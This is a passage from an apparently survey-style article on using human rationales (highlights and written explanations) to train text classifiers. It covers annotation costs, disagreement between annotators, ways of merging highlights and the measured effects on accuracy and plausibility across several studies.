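Zaidan and colleagues thought film reviews were close to the worst case for highlighting, because their annotator marked eight or nine phrases to support a single two-way choice. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tried a task that required much less marking. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judged how relevant a web page was to a search. In one version, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their judgment.

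The researchers collected over 10,000 judgments. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds per judgment when they included an excerpt as an explanation and 27 seconds when they did not. At that rate, explaining 1,000 judgments adds about as much time as making 70 more without explanations.

Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) analyzed the experiment further in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* and found that even workers who completed 20 tasks were slower with the excerpt at first. The difference took most of those tasks to disappear. Only 8% of workers got that far, although they supplied about half of the judgments. Both versions paid $0.05 per task, or about $6 an hour for experienced workers. Someone who found the excerpts slow could have quit or rushed, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay may have affected the results.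 The 29 seconds may therefore partly reflect which workers chose to stay.

Several differences between the tasks help explain why the extra cost was so much lower than in 2007. The web workers copied one passage, while the film annotators marked between 5 and 11 phrases. One passage can also be enough to show that a page is relevant, whereas a film review often mixes praise with criticism, and the annotator has to decide which phrases support the overall verdict. Web workers could type a fixed phrase instead when the page's text could not support their judgment, and they did so about 10% of the time. Kutlu and colleagues add that the film annotators may have thought harder about what to mark.

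The cheaper excerpts are also less precise. Two or three whole sentences contain many words unrelated to the decision, and no excerpt can prove that a page is irrelevant, because the relevant part might be elsewhere. The researchers used the excerpts to check judgments and did not test how much they would help a classifier.

Asking workers for an excerpt improved their labels. The accuracy of a single worker's relevant-or-not judgment rose from 65% to 80%, before anyone had looked at the excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that having to justify an answer discourages careless clicking. A majority vote of five workers who gave no excerpts was 84% accurate, while a vote of three workers who gave them was close to 90% accurate. At the speed of experienced workers, the five judgments take 135 seconds in total and the three with excerpts take 87. Careful annotators have less room to improve.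 The four people in the 2007 study already chose the correct label for 92% to 97% of reviews.

### Written explanations

Having annotators write a reason usually costs more than having them mark one in the text. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) paid annotators $0.60 for each natural language inference label with a written explanation. Their hourly pay of $12 to $18 implies two to three minutes per item. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) paid $0.10 for a plain label on the same task and allowed up to 30 seconds. The two projects hired different people, but at these prices, adding explanations to 1,000 labeled sentence pairs costs $500, the price of 5,000 more plain labels.

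Other projects paid workers less or required more of them. *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (2022) paid $0.10 for explaining which word filled a gap in a sentence. *Teaching Machine Comprehension with Compositional Explanations* (2020) paid $0.50 for each accepted explanation, which had to be worded so that a program could interpret it.

The price of writing explanations also excludes quality control. Checking whether a sentence explains a label is hard to automate, unlike checking that a highlight occurs in the text. In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, a checking task paid $0.15, more than a writing task, and three people evaluated each explanation. For *COPA-SSE* (2022), a set of explanations for commonsense questions, workers earned $0.30 per explanation. Other workers rated these explanations, and where they scored poorly, the best writers earned $0.40 for each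 additional one. The total cost was $8,651.16.

For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues had software reject any explanation that was shorter than three words or copied one of the two sentences. They still had to replace 11% of explanations that followed uninformative templates, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]." After this clean-up, they estimated an error rate of 9.6% overall and almost 20% for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. Workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons, and Camburu and colleagues point out that the workers had an incentive to keep their answers short.

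Annotators may also need training, because they can't explain a label they don't understand. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend inexpensive qualification tests, but warn that for some tasks, such as detecting deception, people may struggle to give good explanations even after intensive training.

### Would more labels do better?

An explanation is worth buying if it improves the classifier more than spending the same money on labels would. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) makes this comparison for images, using Amazon's prices of 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to mark a region in it. With marked regions, a classifier needed at most a third as many images to reach the same performance, and sometimes only a tenth as many when the dataset was very small. The researchers conclude that buying both is worthwhile. But a label and a region together cost 4.8 cents, four times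 the price of a label alone, so using a third as many images would cost more overall. Using a tenth as many would reduce the total cost by more than half.

The 2007 film review experiments allow a similar comparison for text. The linear classifier reached 88.5% accuracy with 1,600 plain labels and 89.2% with 800 labeled reviews, half of them highlighted. At Student 1's speed, those 800 reviews would take as long as about 1,030 plain labels, so highlighting gave higher accuracy in less time. At Student 2's speed, they would take as long as 2,200 plain labels, and a classifier trained on that many might have done better than the one trained on 1,600. The comparison is rough because one of the authors, not the students, made the highlights. Zaidan and colleagues also note that they had not shown that adding highlights helps significantly more than adding reviews.

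Joshi and colleagues first trained BigBird, a model related to BERT, on 1,000 labeled snippets from SST. They then compared three ways to use additional annotation time: labeling new snippets, highlighting the original ones, or labeling and highlighting new ones. They used the average times above to calculate how much annotators could add with time budgets from 10 minutes to 48 hours.

Highlights did best for small budgets. On out-of-domain tests with Amazon, Yelp and longer film reviews, 30 minutes of highlighting (16 snippets) gave about the same average accuracy as 24 hours of labeling (615 new labels).

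This ratio depends partly on how badly the new labels performed. Small batches of them slightly reduced accuracy, and it took at least 24 hours of labeling to improve it noticeably. Joshi and colleagues suspect that their annotators worked differently from those who created the original dataset. Highlighting old snippets didn't change the original labels, so it avoided most of this problem. A developer who can bring back the original annotators might get much more out of additional labels.

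In another test, the classifier had to correctly judge a film review and every version in which someone had changed its meaning. It did so for 71.8% of reviews before any annotation was added.

| Extra annotation time | New labels | Highlights | New labels with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 68.7% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
| 24 hours | 71.6% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| 48 hours | 77.1% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

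Here 30 minutes of highlights again did about as well as 24 hours of labels, but neither result differed much from the starting point. Each figure is an average of three training runs, which often varied by several percentage points. With 48 hours, labels overtook highlights. This was partly inevitable, because the 1,000 original snippets run out after about 31 hours of highlighting. Joshi and colleagues recommend highlights for small budgets, and labels, with or without highlights, for large ones.

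*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text*, the study of medical reports, started with far more labels. The researchers trained two versions of Clinical Longformer, an encoder model pretrained on medical text, to identify which of 69 body sites a cancer had started in. Specialists had produced 99,125 highlights, of which 96,679 were available for training. The researchers added these to the training set as separate short texts, and for comparison, they added the same number of newly labeled reports instead.

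| Training data | Macro-F1, standard version | Macro-F1, version with extra attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| Same reports and 96,679 highlights | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| Same reports and 96,679 further reports | 0.611 | 0.625 |

The additional reports helped more than the highlights in both versions. The highlights made almost no difference to the standard version. In the version with the extra attention layer, they produced most of the improvement that the additional reports did, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two results overlap. The researchers advise anyone who mainly wants accuracy to label more reports.

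However, they matched the number of items, not the time spent on them. A highlight averaged 14 words, from a report of nearly 600 words that the specialist had already read to check its diagnosis. Someone had to read and label each additional report from scratch. If marking a highlight takes a tenth as long as that, the same time would have produced fewer than 10,000 additional labeled reports, and the result could have been different.

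The highlighted reports used for training were also unusual because they were cases that an earlier model had got wrong. Specialists reviewed about 10% of the reports coded by an automatic system and supplied highlights when they disagreed with its first choice of diagnosis. Most of the test reports, however, came from the general collection. About 83% of the training reports were from New Jersey, compared with 49% of the test reports. The researchers selected the additional reports at random, so these may have been more like the test reports, which would have given them an advantage unrelated to the value of highlights.

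The medical study also used only one way of learning from highlights in its main experiments. In preliminary tests, using highlights as word-level labels or to guide the model's attention had worked less well. The researchers do agree with the 2007 paper that annotators make the best use of their time when they label and highlight a document at the same time.

The two larger experiments conflict less than they seem to. Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labels and found that highlights helped mainly on texts from new sources. The medical researchers had 87,252 labeled reports and tested on more reports from the same three cancer registries. Together, the results suggest that highlights are most worthwhile when labels are scarce or the classifier will have to handle unfamiliar kinds of text.

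Labels are also becoming cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, human labels cost $0.083 each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. If highlighting a comment takes a person as long as labeling it, one highlighted comment costs as much as about 77 machine labels. Where machine labels are good enough, human highlights are worth paying for only if they provide something that even a very large number of labels can't.

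### Explaining only some of the texts

Developers don't have to pay for highlights on every text. In the 2007 experiments, highlighting 400 of 800 reviews gave 89.2% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for highlighting all of them. Zaidan and colleagues also simulated a "lazy annotator" by keeping a random share of the highlights in every review, and this worked about as well as fully highlighting the same share of reviews. They suspected that real lazy annotators would do even better, because the phrases people notice first are quick to mark and may also be the most useful.

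For BigBird, the choice of texts to highlight mattered more than the number. Joshi and colleagues highlighted 5%, 15% or 50% of the SST training snippets, choosing them either at random or by one of four rules. The most successful rule used a classifier trained without highlights and picked the snippets in which even the highest word attributions were low, so no word stood out as the reason for the label. The table shows the resulting accuracy on Movies, one of the out-of-domain tests.

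| Share of snippets highlighted | Random choice | Snippets with the lowest top attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| 15% | 86.2% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 89.8% | 93.5% |

Accuracy was 89.8% with no highlights and 95.5% with highlights on every snippet. Highlighting a well-chosen 5% of snippets matched the full set. But results got worse as the share grew to 50%, which Joshi and colleagues call counterintuitive, and highlighting a random half did no better than using no highlights. On artificial sentences that test specific language skills, only the full set of highlights helped. A developer could reasonably start by highlighting a small, carefully selected subset, but adding more highlights may not improve the classifier.

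It is less clear whether to concentrate on particular categories. Zaidan and colleagues suggested asking for highlights only in the rarer ones, where the classifier has the least to learn from. The medical researchers instead added up to 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites, which generally lowered overall performance and had inconsistent effects on individual sites. They now suggest considering the rarer sites as well.

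### Word lists and rules

With a word list, annotators don't have to highlight individual texts. The computer marks every listed word in a text, and explanation regularisation treats the marks as if an annotator had made them. Joshi and colleagues cite Liu and Avci (2019) and Kennedy and colleagues (2020) as earlier examples of applying such task-wide knowledge to every training text. A list can also name words that the classifier should ignore. In hate speech detection, for instance, a developer could list the names of religious and ethnic groups so that the classifier doesn't treat a mention of a group as evidence of hate.

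Joshi and colleagues highlighted words in SST using AFINN and SenticNet, two existing lists of words with sentiment ratings, so nobody had to annotate the snippets by hand. With input × gradient as the guided attribution and absolute error as the penalty, models trained on these highlights did about as well on texts from other sources as models trained on human highlights.

| Training | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
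|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Human highlights | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Word lists | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% |

Joshi and colleagues think the lists contain general knowledge about sentiment, while highlights also include details specific to SST. On the artificial sentences, however, most classifiers trained with the lists failed more often than one trained without explanations. This may be partly because a list doesn't account for context. Sentiment analysis is also an unusually favorable case, because other people had already compiled the lists. Natural language inference has no obvious equivalent, since whether "yard" matters depends on the other sentence in the pair.

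A written explanation can also apply to many texts if a program turns it into a rule. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock et al., 2018), annotators explained their labels in ordinary sentences. Software turned each explanation into a rule, used the rules to label other texts, and trained a classifier on the resulting labels. In three tasks that involved finding relationships stated in a text, people produced classifiers of similar quality 5 to 100 times faster by writing explanations than by labeling alone. Individual rules made mistakes, but each could label any number of new texts without more work from annotators.

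## How far do annotators agree, and whose reasons are copied?

An explanation contains one person's reasons for a label, and another person may have different ones. The four people whom Zaidan and colleagues timed all highlighted the same 100 film reviews. When they chose the labels themselves, any two of them agreed on 92% to 97% of the reviews, and all four agreed on 89%. They differed far more in which passages they highlighted.

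### Different words for the same label

Each row of the table shows what share of one person's highlights overlapped a highlight by someone else.

| Highlights by | Student 1 | Student 2 | Author 1 | Author 2 | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 (5.0 per review) | – | 69.6% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 91.4% |
| Student 2 (10.1 per review) | 42.3% | – | 50.2% | 67.8% | 80.9% |
| Author 1 (6.5 per review) | 49.0% | 68.0% | – | 79.9% | 90.9% |
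| Author 2 (11.4 per review) | 39.7% | 56.2% | 49.3% | – | 75.5% |

Student 1 highlighted five phrases per review and Student 2 highlighted 10. Of Student 1's highlights, 69.6% overlapped one of Student 2's, but only 42.3% of Student 2's overlapped one of Student 1's. Most of that difference comes from quantity, because many of Student 2's phrases had no possible counterpart. Quantity doesn't explain all the disagreement, though, since Student 2 still missed about 30% of Student 1's highlights. About a quarter of Author 2's highlights overlapped nobody else's.

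The percentages also overstate agreement, because a single shared word counted as an overlap and the pairwise figures exclude reviews that the two people labeled differently.

The annotators sometimes cited the same words for opposite labels. Four phrases that Author 1 marked as reasons for a positive label overlapped phrases that Author 2 marked as reasons for an incorrect negative label. One began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". It contains both criticism and praise, so either reader could cite it. The 2007 classifier considers each word separately, so Author 1's highlight would have trained it to treat "flaws" as a sign of a good review.

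### Merging several highlights

HateXplain's labels are less certain than those of film reviews. Mathew and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They set aside 919 posts for which the three annotators chose three different labels. For each post that the majority found hateful or offensive, two or three people then highlighted words to justify that label. The researchers tried to use the original annotators for this but couldn't always, so some people explained a label that others had chosen.

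Explanation regularisation needs one target per post, so someone has to merge the annotators' highlights. In the invented post "Those people are vermin, send them home", one annotator might mark only "vermin", another "vermin, send them home", and a third everything except "those".

| Rule | Merged highlight |
|---|---|
| Union (at least one person marked the word) | people are vermin, send them home |
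| Majority vote | vermin, send them home |
| Intersection (everyone marked the word) | vermin |

The union of the annotators' marks preserves every annotator's reading of the post, but it also includes any careless marks. The intersection keeps only the text that every annotator marked, so it is never longer than the shortest annotation and can be empty.

Mathew and colleagues average the highlights instead, as does the more recent *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026). In the example, "vermin" averages 1, each word of "send them home" averages 2/3, "people" and "are" average 1/3, and "those" averages 0. Mathew and colleagues then apply a softmax, which takes the exponential of each average and divides each result by their total, so that the targets add up to 1. This flattens the differences, so "vermin" gets 22% of the target and "those" gets 8%, although no annotator marked it.

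To sharpen the target, they divide the averages by a number called the temperature before taking exponentials. With a temperature of 0.2, "vermin" gets 61%, each word of "send them home" gets 11%, and "people" and "are" get about 2% each. A low temperature moves the target close to the intersection. They tuned the temperature on validation data and say they chose their settings by classification performance. How much a minority's highlight counts therefore depends on what helps predict the labels.

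*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* describes its rule as a majority vote. The rule keeps a word if at least 50% of the people who highlighted the post marked it. A word needs two votes if three people highlighted the post, but only one if two people did, so with two people the rule keeps every word that either of them marked. A word with one vote can therefore be included in the target for one post and excluded for another just because the posts had different numbers of annotators.

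When many people annotate the same text, the number who mark each word is informative. For *PALRACE* (2021), a reading comprehension dataset, dozens of people marked each passage, and the researchers counted how many chose each word. Each person could mark at most five words, so a high count means many people gave the word priority. At least a week later, participants earned a bonus if they could answer the question with only the marked words visible. Few projects could afford this procedure for thousands of texts.

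Researchers can also use agreement to filter out bad work. Kutlu and colleagues expected accurate judges of web pages to choose similar excerpts, so they used the overlap between excerpts to discard some judgments before combining the rest. This filtering makes sense when a question has one correct answer. They also point out that on subjective tasks, an excerpt can show that an unusual answer is reasonable. A filter based on overlap might remove those answers.

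### What an unmarked word means

The 2007 guidelines allowed annotators to skim plot summaries, even if they missed some evidence there. Anyone who went back over a paragraph to find more was "probably doing too much work". An unmarked word may therefore be irrelevant, or the annotator may have skipped it. In the overlap table, about 60% of Author 2's highlights, or nearly seven phrases per review, overlapped nothing that Student 1 had marked. If even half of those were good evidence, Student 1 missed more than three such phrases per review.

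Many explanation losses don't allow for this. The squared error in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* has a target of 0 for every unmarked word, so attention to any of them raises the penalty. KL divergence has the same effect when attention weights add up to 1, because any weight on an unmarked word leaves less for the marked ones. Even the lenient order loss penalizes the model when an unmarked word scores higher than a marked one.

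Suppose an annotator marked only "extraordinarily horrendous" in the film review from earlier. Squared error and KL divergence would then discourage the classifier from attending to "waste any more words on it", which is also good evidence of a negative review. Merging annotations by intersection makes this worse, because a word is treated as irrelevant if any one annotator leaves it out. Merging by union reduces the problem.

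The contrast documents of 2007 largely avoid this problem because they place no condition on unmarked words, so the classifier can still learn from the labels that an unmarked phrase matters.

### When can people explain a label?

Merging highlights also assumes that the annotators were all answering the same question. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that "why does this text have this label?" is too open-ended to ask directly, so researchers substitute narrower questions. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, while a 2020 sentiment study asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. Both had annotators mark only words that supported the label. If a review is positive because its praise outweighs its criticism, the highlight contains the praise but doesn't show that it was weighed against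 the criticism.

Some labels, such as "normal" in HateXplain, have no words to support them. For normal posts, Mathew and colleagues used an artificial target that spreads attention evenly over every word, although no annotator had said that all the words mattered equally.

Tan classifies highlights as evidence, which shows what supports a label but not how it does so. A written explanation can describe the mechanism, such as "it" in one sentence referring to an album named in another. It can also give a procedure, such as checking whether "and his wife" appears between two names. A program can follow that procedure without understanding marriage, and Tan notes that psychologists don't count such instructions as explanations.

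People may also be unable to explain labels that they can assign correctly. Tan borrows an example from the psychologists Wilson and Keil: most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. Explaining a judgment also requires people to report on their own thinking, and Tan cites research from 1977 showing that such reports can be very inaccurate. In studies of admissions decisions, people have used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race.

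For some tasks, people can't reliably assign the label. Tan distinguishes emulation tasks, in which a model learns to copy human judgments, from discovery tasks, in which the label comes from events in the world, such as how popular a post became. Annotators can still produce explanations for discovery tasks, just as Author 2 found phrases to support wrong labels.

Even sound explanations leave out steps. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the second states only that the bikers are on a stone road. One annotator wrote that the spectators implied a bike competition, which is irrelevant to the label. Other annotators repeated the second sentence, perhaps because there was little else to say.

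Tan's case rests on psychology and selected examples, so it doesn't show how often annotators' explanations fail. How much the failures matter depends on the purpose. A highlight can improve accuracy as long as it marks words that predict the label, even if those words didn't influence the annotator. If the goal is a classifier that decides for the same reasons as people, the highlights have to capture those reasons, which is much harder to establish. Tan accepts that incomplete explanations can be useful but objects to treating them as one more set of uniform labels.

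### Differences between groups of annotators

Some of the variation between annotators may be related to their demographics. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, recruited 124 people from each of six groups: Black, Latino and white annotators, each split into under 36 and over 37. Each annotator labeled and highlighted about ten texts, and every text went to one person from each group. Annotators chose the labels themselves, because people often make mistakes when they explain someone else's choice.

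The texts came from SST, DynaSent (customer reviews) and CoS-E (commonsense questions). To separate disagreement about reasons from disagreement about labels, the researchers compared highlights only when all six groups had chosen the same label. This left 152 of 263 texts from SST, 209 of 480 from DynaSent and 161 of 500 from CoS-E. Even when annotators agree on the label, different highlights can be equally reasonable. For a CoS-E question about where people would be standing in a line outside, annotators who all answer "bus depot" might mark "people standing", "a line outside" or both.

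On average, white annotators' highlights were more similar to everyone else's. Young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar, especially on the two sentiment datasets.

Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 encoder models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on labels alone. They computed attributions with attention rollout and with a method that passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among the words. On the sentiment datasets, the attributions generally matched older annotators' highlights better than those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity, except on SST, where they matched young white annotators better than older white annotators. With the second method, token F1 averaged 0.29, and the average difference between a model's best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054. On CoS-E, the match differed little between groups. Larger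 models predicted labels better, but their attributions usually matched the highlights less well, and the differences between groups were no smaller.

None of these models was trained on highlights, so their bias toward some groups' reasons came from something else, perhaps the texts. Training on highlights could reduce or increase this bias, depending on who supplies them.

Jakobsen and colleagues warn that a model that reaches the right answers for reasons only some groups share will probably be less reliable for the others. Their results don't settle this. When a model's labels agreed well with a group's, its attributions did not necessarily match that group's highlights. The groups were also hard to define. Many people whom the recruitment site listed as Latino described themselves as white in the survey, and the researchers replaced these participants.

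### Gaps between the groups that posts target

A classifier's explanations may also be less plausible for posts about some groups than others. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) measured this on HateXplain in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*. They grouped posts by target, such as women or refugees, not by annotator.

For each post, they measured plausibility by the area under the precision-recall curve, as DeYoung and colleagues did. They averaged this over the posts about each of eight target groups and took the worst-case gap:

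gap = highest group average − lowest group average

To reduce the gap, they trained RoBERTa with a loss in three parts:

total loss = classification loss + 0.2 × highlight loss + 0.5 × adversarial loss

The highlight loss trains a second head to predict which words people marked. The adversarial loss trains a third head to predict the target group from the vector the classifier uses to choose a label, while training the shared network in the opposite direction, to make the group harder to detect. The researchers hoped that attributions would vary less between groups as a result. They couldn't minimize the gap directly because it depends on attributions computed after training and on which groups score highest and lowest.

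The gap was measured with two attribution methods. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text. SHAP estimates each word's average contribution when it is added to different combinations of the other words.

| RoBERTa trained with | Accuracy | Plausibility (Integrated Gradients) | Gap (Integrated Gradients) | Gap (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
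| Labels and highlights | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| Labels and adversary | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| All three | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

Highlights raised overall plausibility the most but hardly narrowed the gap between groups. The adversary narrowed it more. As the researchers raised the adversary's weight from 0.1 to 1.0, the average gap fell from 0.048 to 0.024. The full model scored higher than an ordinary BERT classifier for every group, rising from 0.58 to 0.63 for posts about women and from 0.47 to 0.60 for posts about refugees. The smaller gap therefore did not come from lower scores for the best-matched groups.

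The exact numbers are less certain than the pattern. BERT's averages of 0.58 and 0.47 differ by 0.11, but Talukdar and colleagues report a gap of 0.08. RoBERTa trained on labels alone has an accuracy of 69.2% in their main comparison and 74.8% in the table above. It is also unclear how much the adversary reduces accuracy, if at all. When they add it to labels and highlights, accuracy rises from 75.6% to 76.3% in one table and falls from 78.4% to 76.8% in another. They report results from a single random seed, and they measured the gap on posts drawn from the whole dataset, including the training posts.

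A gap in scores may also come from the highlights. If annotators agree less about which words matter in posts about refugees, even an ideal classifier would score lower on those posts. Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous highlights limit the scores and that higher plausibility doesn't make the explanations faithful.

### Guidelines that build in a theory

Annotation guidelines influence which reasons people look for. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) bases its guidelines on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on a few basic concerns. The guidelines use five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Two specialists used them to annotate 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese comments on politicians' Instagram posts.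 They gave each comment with moral content up to three moral labels and highlighted the fewest words that justified each label.

In the comment "People HATE you, bunch of criminals", annotators marked the first three words as the reason for a harm label and the last three as the reason for a cheating label. Someone asked only to mark the hateful words would have had no cause to divide the comment this way. The guidelines also discouraged annotators from using the same words for two labels, so if one insult was offensive on two grounds, they had to look for other words to support the second.

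The specialists had no moral label in common for 306 of the 3,500 hateful comments, or 8.7%. Their agreement, corrected for chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for the first label, 0.67 for the second and 0.61 for the third. These scores are hard to interpret because the formula gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, and moral categories such as harm and cheating have no natural order. The scores also don't measure agreement about the highlighted words.

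Vargas and colleagues deliberately chose two women as annotators who differed in politics, race and home region. But they used only the first annotator's highlights as the target in training, so the classifier could not learn the second annotator's perspective from her highlights.

The choice of guidelines also affects comparisons between models. Vargas and colleagues trained BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, on the moral highlights and reached a token F1 of 0.896. The method from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained on ordinary hate speech highlights for the same comments, scored 0.745. They concluded that moral highlights produce a closer match with human reasons. However, each score measures agreement with a different set of highlights. BERTimbau trained on labels alone already scored 0.846 against the moral highlights, so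 about two-thirds of the difference was present without training on any highlights.

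## Does the training make classifiers more accurate?

Highlights removed about a third of the 2007 linear classifier's errors on film reviews. They may help neural classifiers such as BERT less, because these classifiers have already learned a great deal about language before being trained on a task. Researchers have looked into whether training on highlights makes a classifier more accurate on texts like its training texts or on texts from other sources, lets it learn from fewer labeled texts, or keeps it from relying on a spurious cue. The evidence for these benefits differs a lot.

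### Texts like the training texts

Early results in natural language inference were discouraging. Camburu and colleagues, who collected the e-SNLI explanations, trained one model to write an explanation and then predict the label from it, and another to produce both from the same internal representation. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) report in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* that neither was significantly more accurate than a model trained on labels alone.

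Kamp and colleagues also describe an attempt by Hase and Bansal, in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2022). For each sentence pair, their system looked up explanations written for other pairs and gave them to the classifier along with the two sentences. Hase and Bansal set out six conditions for this to help, one of which is that an explanation must be relevant to more than the pair it was written for. They concluded that e-SNLI doesn't meet the conditions. An explanation such as "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" is little help with a pair about a sleeping dog. Kamp and colleagues note that the same approach did improve RoBERTa models on an artificial task.

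Stacey and colleagues did better with explanation regularisation. They turned each written explanation into a highlight by marking the words it shared with the sentence pair, except for very common words. In one pair, the first sentence describes a wet dog swimming towards the camera, and the second describes a dog sleeping in his bed. The explanation is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims", so the marked words are "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". They then used a squared-error penalty to guide attention in three of the last layer's 12 sets of weights. Guiding all 12 helped less, perhaps because the sets serve different functions.

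Training on explanations raised BERT's accuracy from 89.77% to 90.17%, averaged over 25 training runs. This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only about 39 more correct labels on 9,824 test pairs. DeBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, improved from 92.59% to 92.69%, or about 10 more correct labels. The form of the explanation made little difference. On validation data, BERT gained 0.46 percentage points from written explanations, 0.52 from highlights and 0.57 from both together.

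Joshi and colleagues found no significant improvement on texts similar to the training data. BigBird's accuracy on SST was 94.2% without highlights and ranged from 93.8% to 94.9% with them, across 18 combinations of attribution method and penalty.

### Highlights that mislead

One reason for such small gains may be that some highlights are harmful. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) examined this in *What to Learn, and How* using MultiRC, a dataset in which a classifier reads a passage and a question and decides whether a proposed answer is true. In one passage, a girl named Susan has five friends and calls them all. A model that chose its own words to read missed "five" and wrongly rejected the answer 5. When it saw only the sentences people had highlighted, it got the answer right.

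Across the dataset, an ordinary BERT classifier was 68% accurate on full passages and 74% accurate on the highlighted sentences alone. The highlights therefore contain information that BERT doesn't use well when given the full passage. But of the 26% of cases that BERT got wrong from the highlights, it got 27% right from the full passage. These figures imply that replacing the passage with the highlights corrected about 13% of all answers and turned about 7% from right to wrong.

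Carton and colleagues then randomly deleted about 40% of the highlighted words, which eliminated the highlights' advantage over full passages. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On e-SNLI and on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, highlights were useful only if they kept more than 90% of their words. Annotators therefore reduce accuracy more by missing a relevant word than by marking an unnecessary one.

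Kamp and colleagues recommend merging annotators' highlights by union for HateXplain, but the experiment doesn't show that either union or intersection is better. ModernBERT's F1 rose by 22% to about 0.61 with the union, and by 14% to about 0.62 with the intersection. The union's gain was larger because its baseline was lower. The classifiers trained without highlights should have been equivalent, but they scored 0.499 in the union comparison and 0.547 in the intersection comparison, presumably because of chance differences between training runs.

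Carton and colleagues used their findings to change how a BERT selector and a BERT predictor learn from highlights. They penalized missed words differently from extra ones, made the selector choose whole sentences, marked the selected words for the predictor instead of hiding the rest, and ignored highlights that had misled an ordinary classifier. Accuracy improved by 3% on MultiRC but only 0.4% on e-SNLI.

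E-SNLI highlights can also look more useful than they are. When Carton and colleagues trained BERT on both full texts and highlighted words alone, it predicted labels from the highlighted words with almost 100% accuracy. They attribute this to the dataset's instructions, which told annotators to highlight differently depending on the label. A classifier could therefore learn to recognize the label from the pattern of highlighting. That wouldn't help it label new texts, which have no highlights.

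### Is there a trade-off with plausibility?

A developer may want attributions that look more like human reasons, even if this makes the classifier's labels slightly less accurate. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) trained many versions of the same classifier to see how much this reduces accuracy.

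Their method doesn't put an attribution into the loss. The classifier reads the highlighted words as a short text, and also reads sets of words chosen at random from the same text. If s(h) is its score for the correct label on the highlight, and s(r₁) and s(r₂) are its scores for that label on two random sets, the added loss is

−log [ exp s(h) / (exp s(h) + exp s(r₁) + exp s(r₂)) ]

The highlight loss is small when the highlight supports the label much more strongly than the random words do. The researchers weighted the ordinary classification loss by w and the highlight loss by 1 − w, then trained 30 versions with different values of w. For the neural models, they trained only the final classification layer on highlights.

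The table compares one chosen version of each classifier with the version trained on labels alone. The first number is the change in accuracy and the second is the change in plausibility, both in percentage points. Plausibility here means how closely LIME attributions match human highlights. DistilBERT and BERT-Mini are small versions of BERT.

| Classifier | HateXplain, without offensive posts | Movies | Positive and negative tweets |
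|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.80 / +1.11 | −0.28 / +0.50 | +0.09 / +1.32 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.84 / +2.46 | +0.28 / +0.39 | +0.37 / +0.64 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | −9.35 / +6.96 | +0.56 / +0.85 | +0.24 / +0.40 |

Training classifiers to match human highlights raised test accuracy in five of the nine cases in Resck and colleagues' study. Accuracy fell most clearly on hate speech, especially for the simplest classifier. Resck and colleagues argue that a trade-off is unavoidable because training towards the highlights moves a classifier away from the setting that best fits the labels. This is true of the training data, but a classifier that fits its training labels slightly less closely can be more accurate on test data. The reported results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers picked the versions by hand after seeing the test results.

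### Texts from other sources

Larger improvements appear on out-of-domain tests. Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird on SST and tested it on other reviews. For natural language inference, they trained it on e-SNLI and tested it on MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. They also used contrast sets, which a classifier passes only if it correctly labels both the original text and every version edited to change its meaning.

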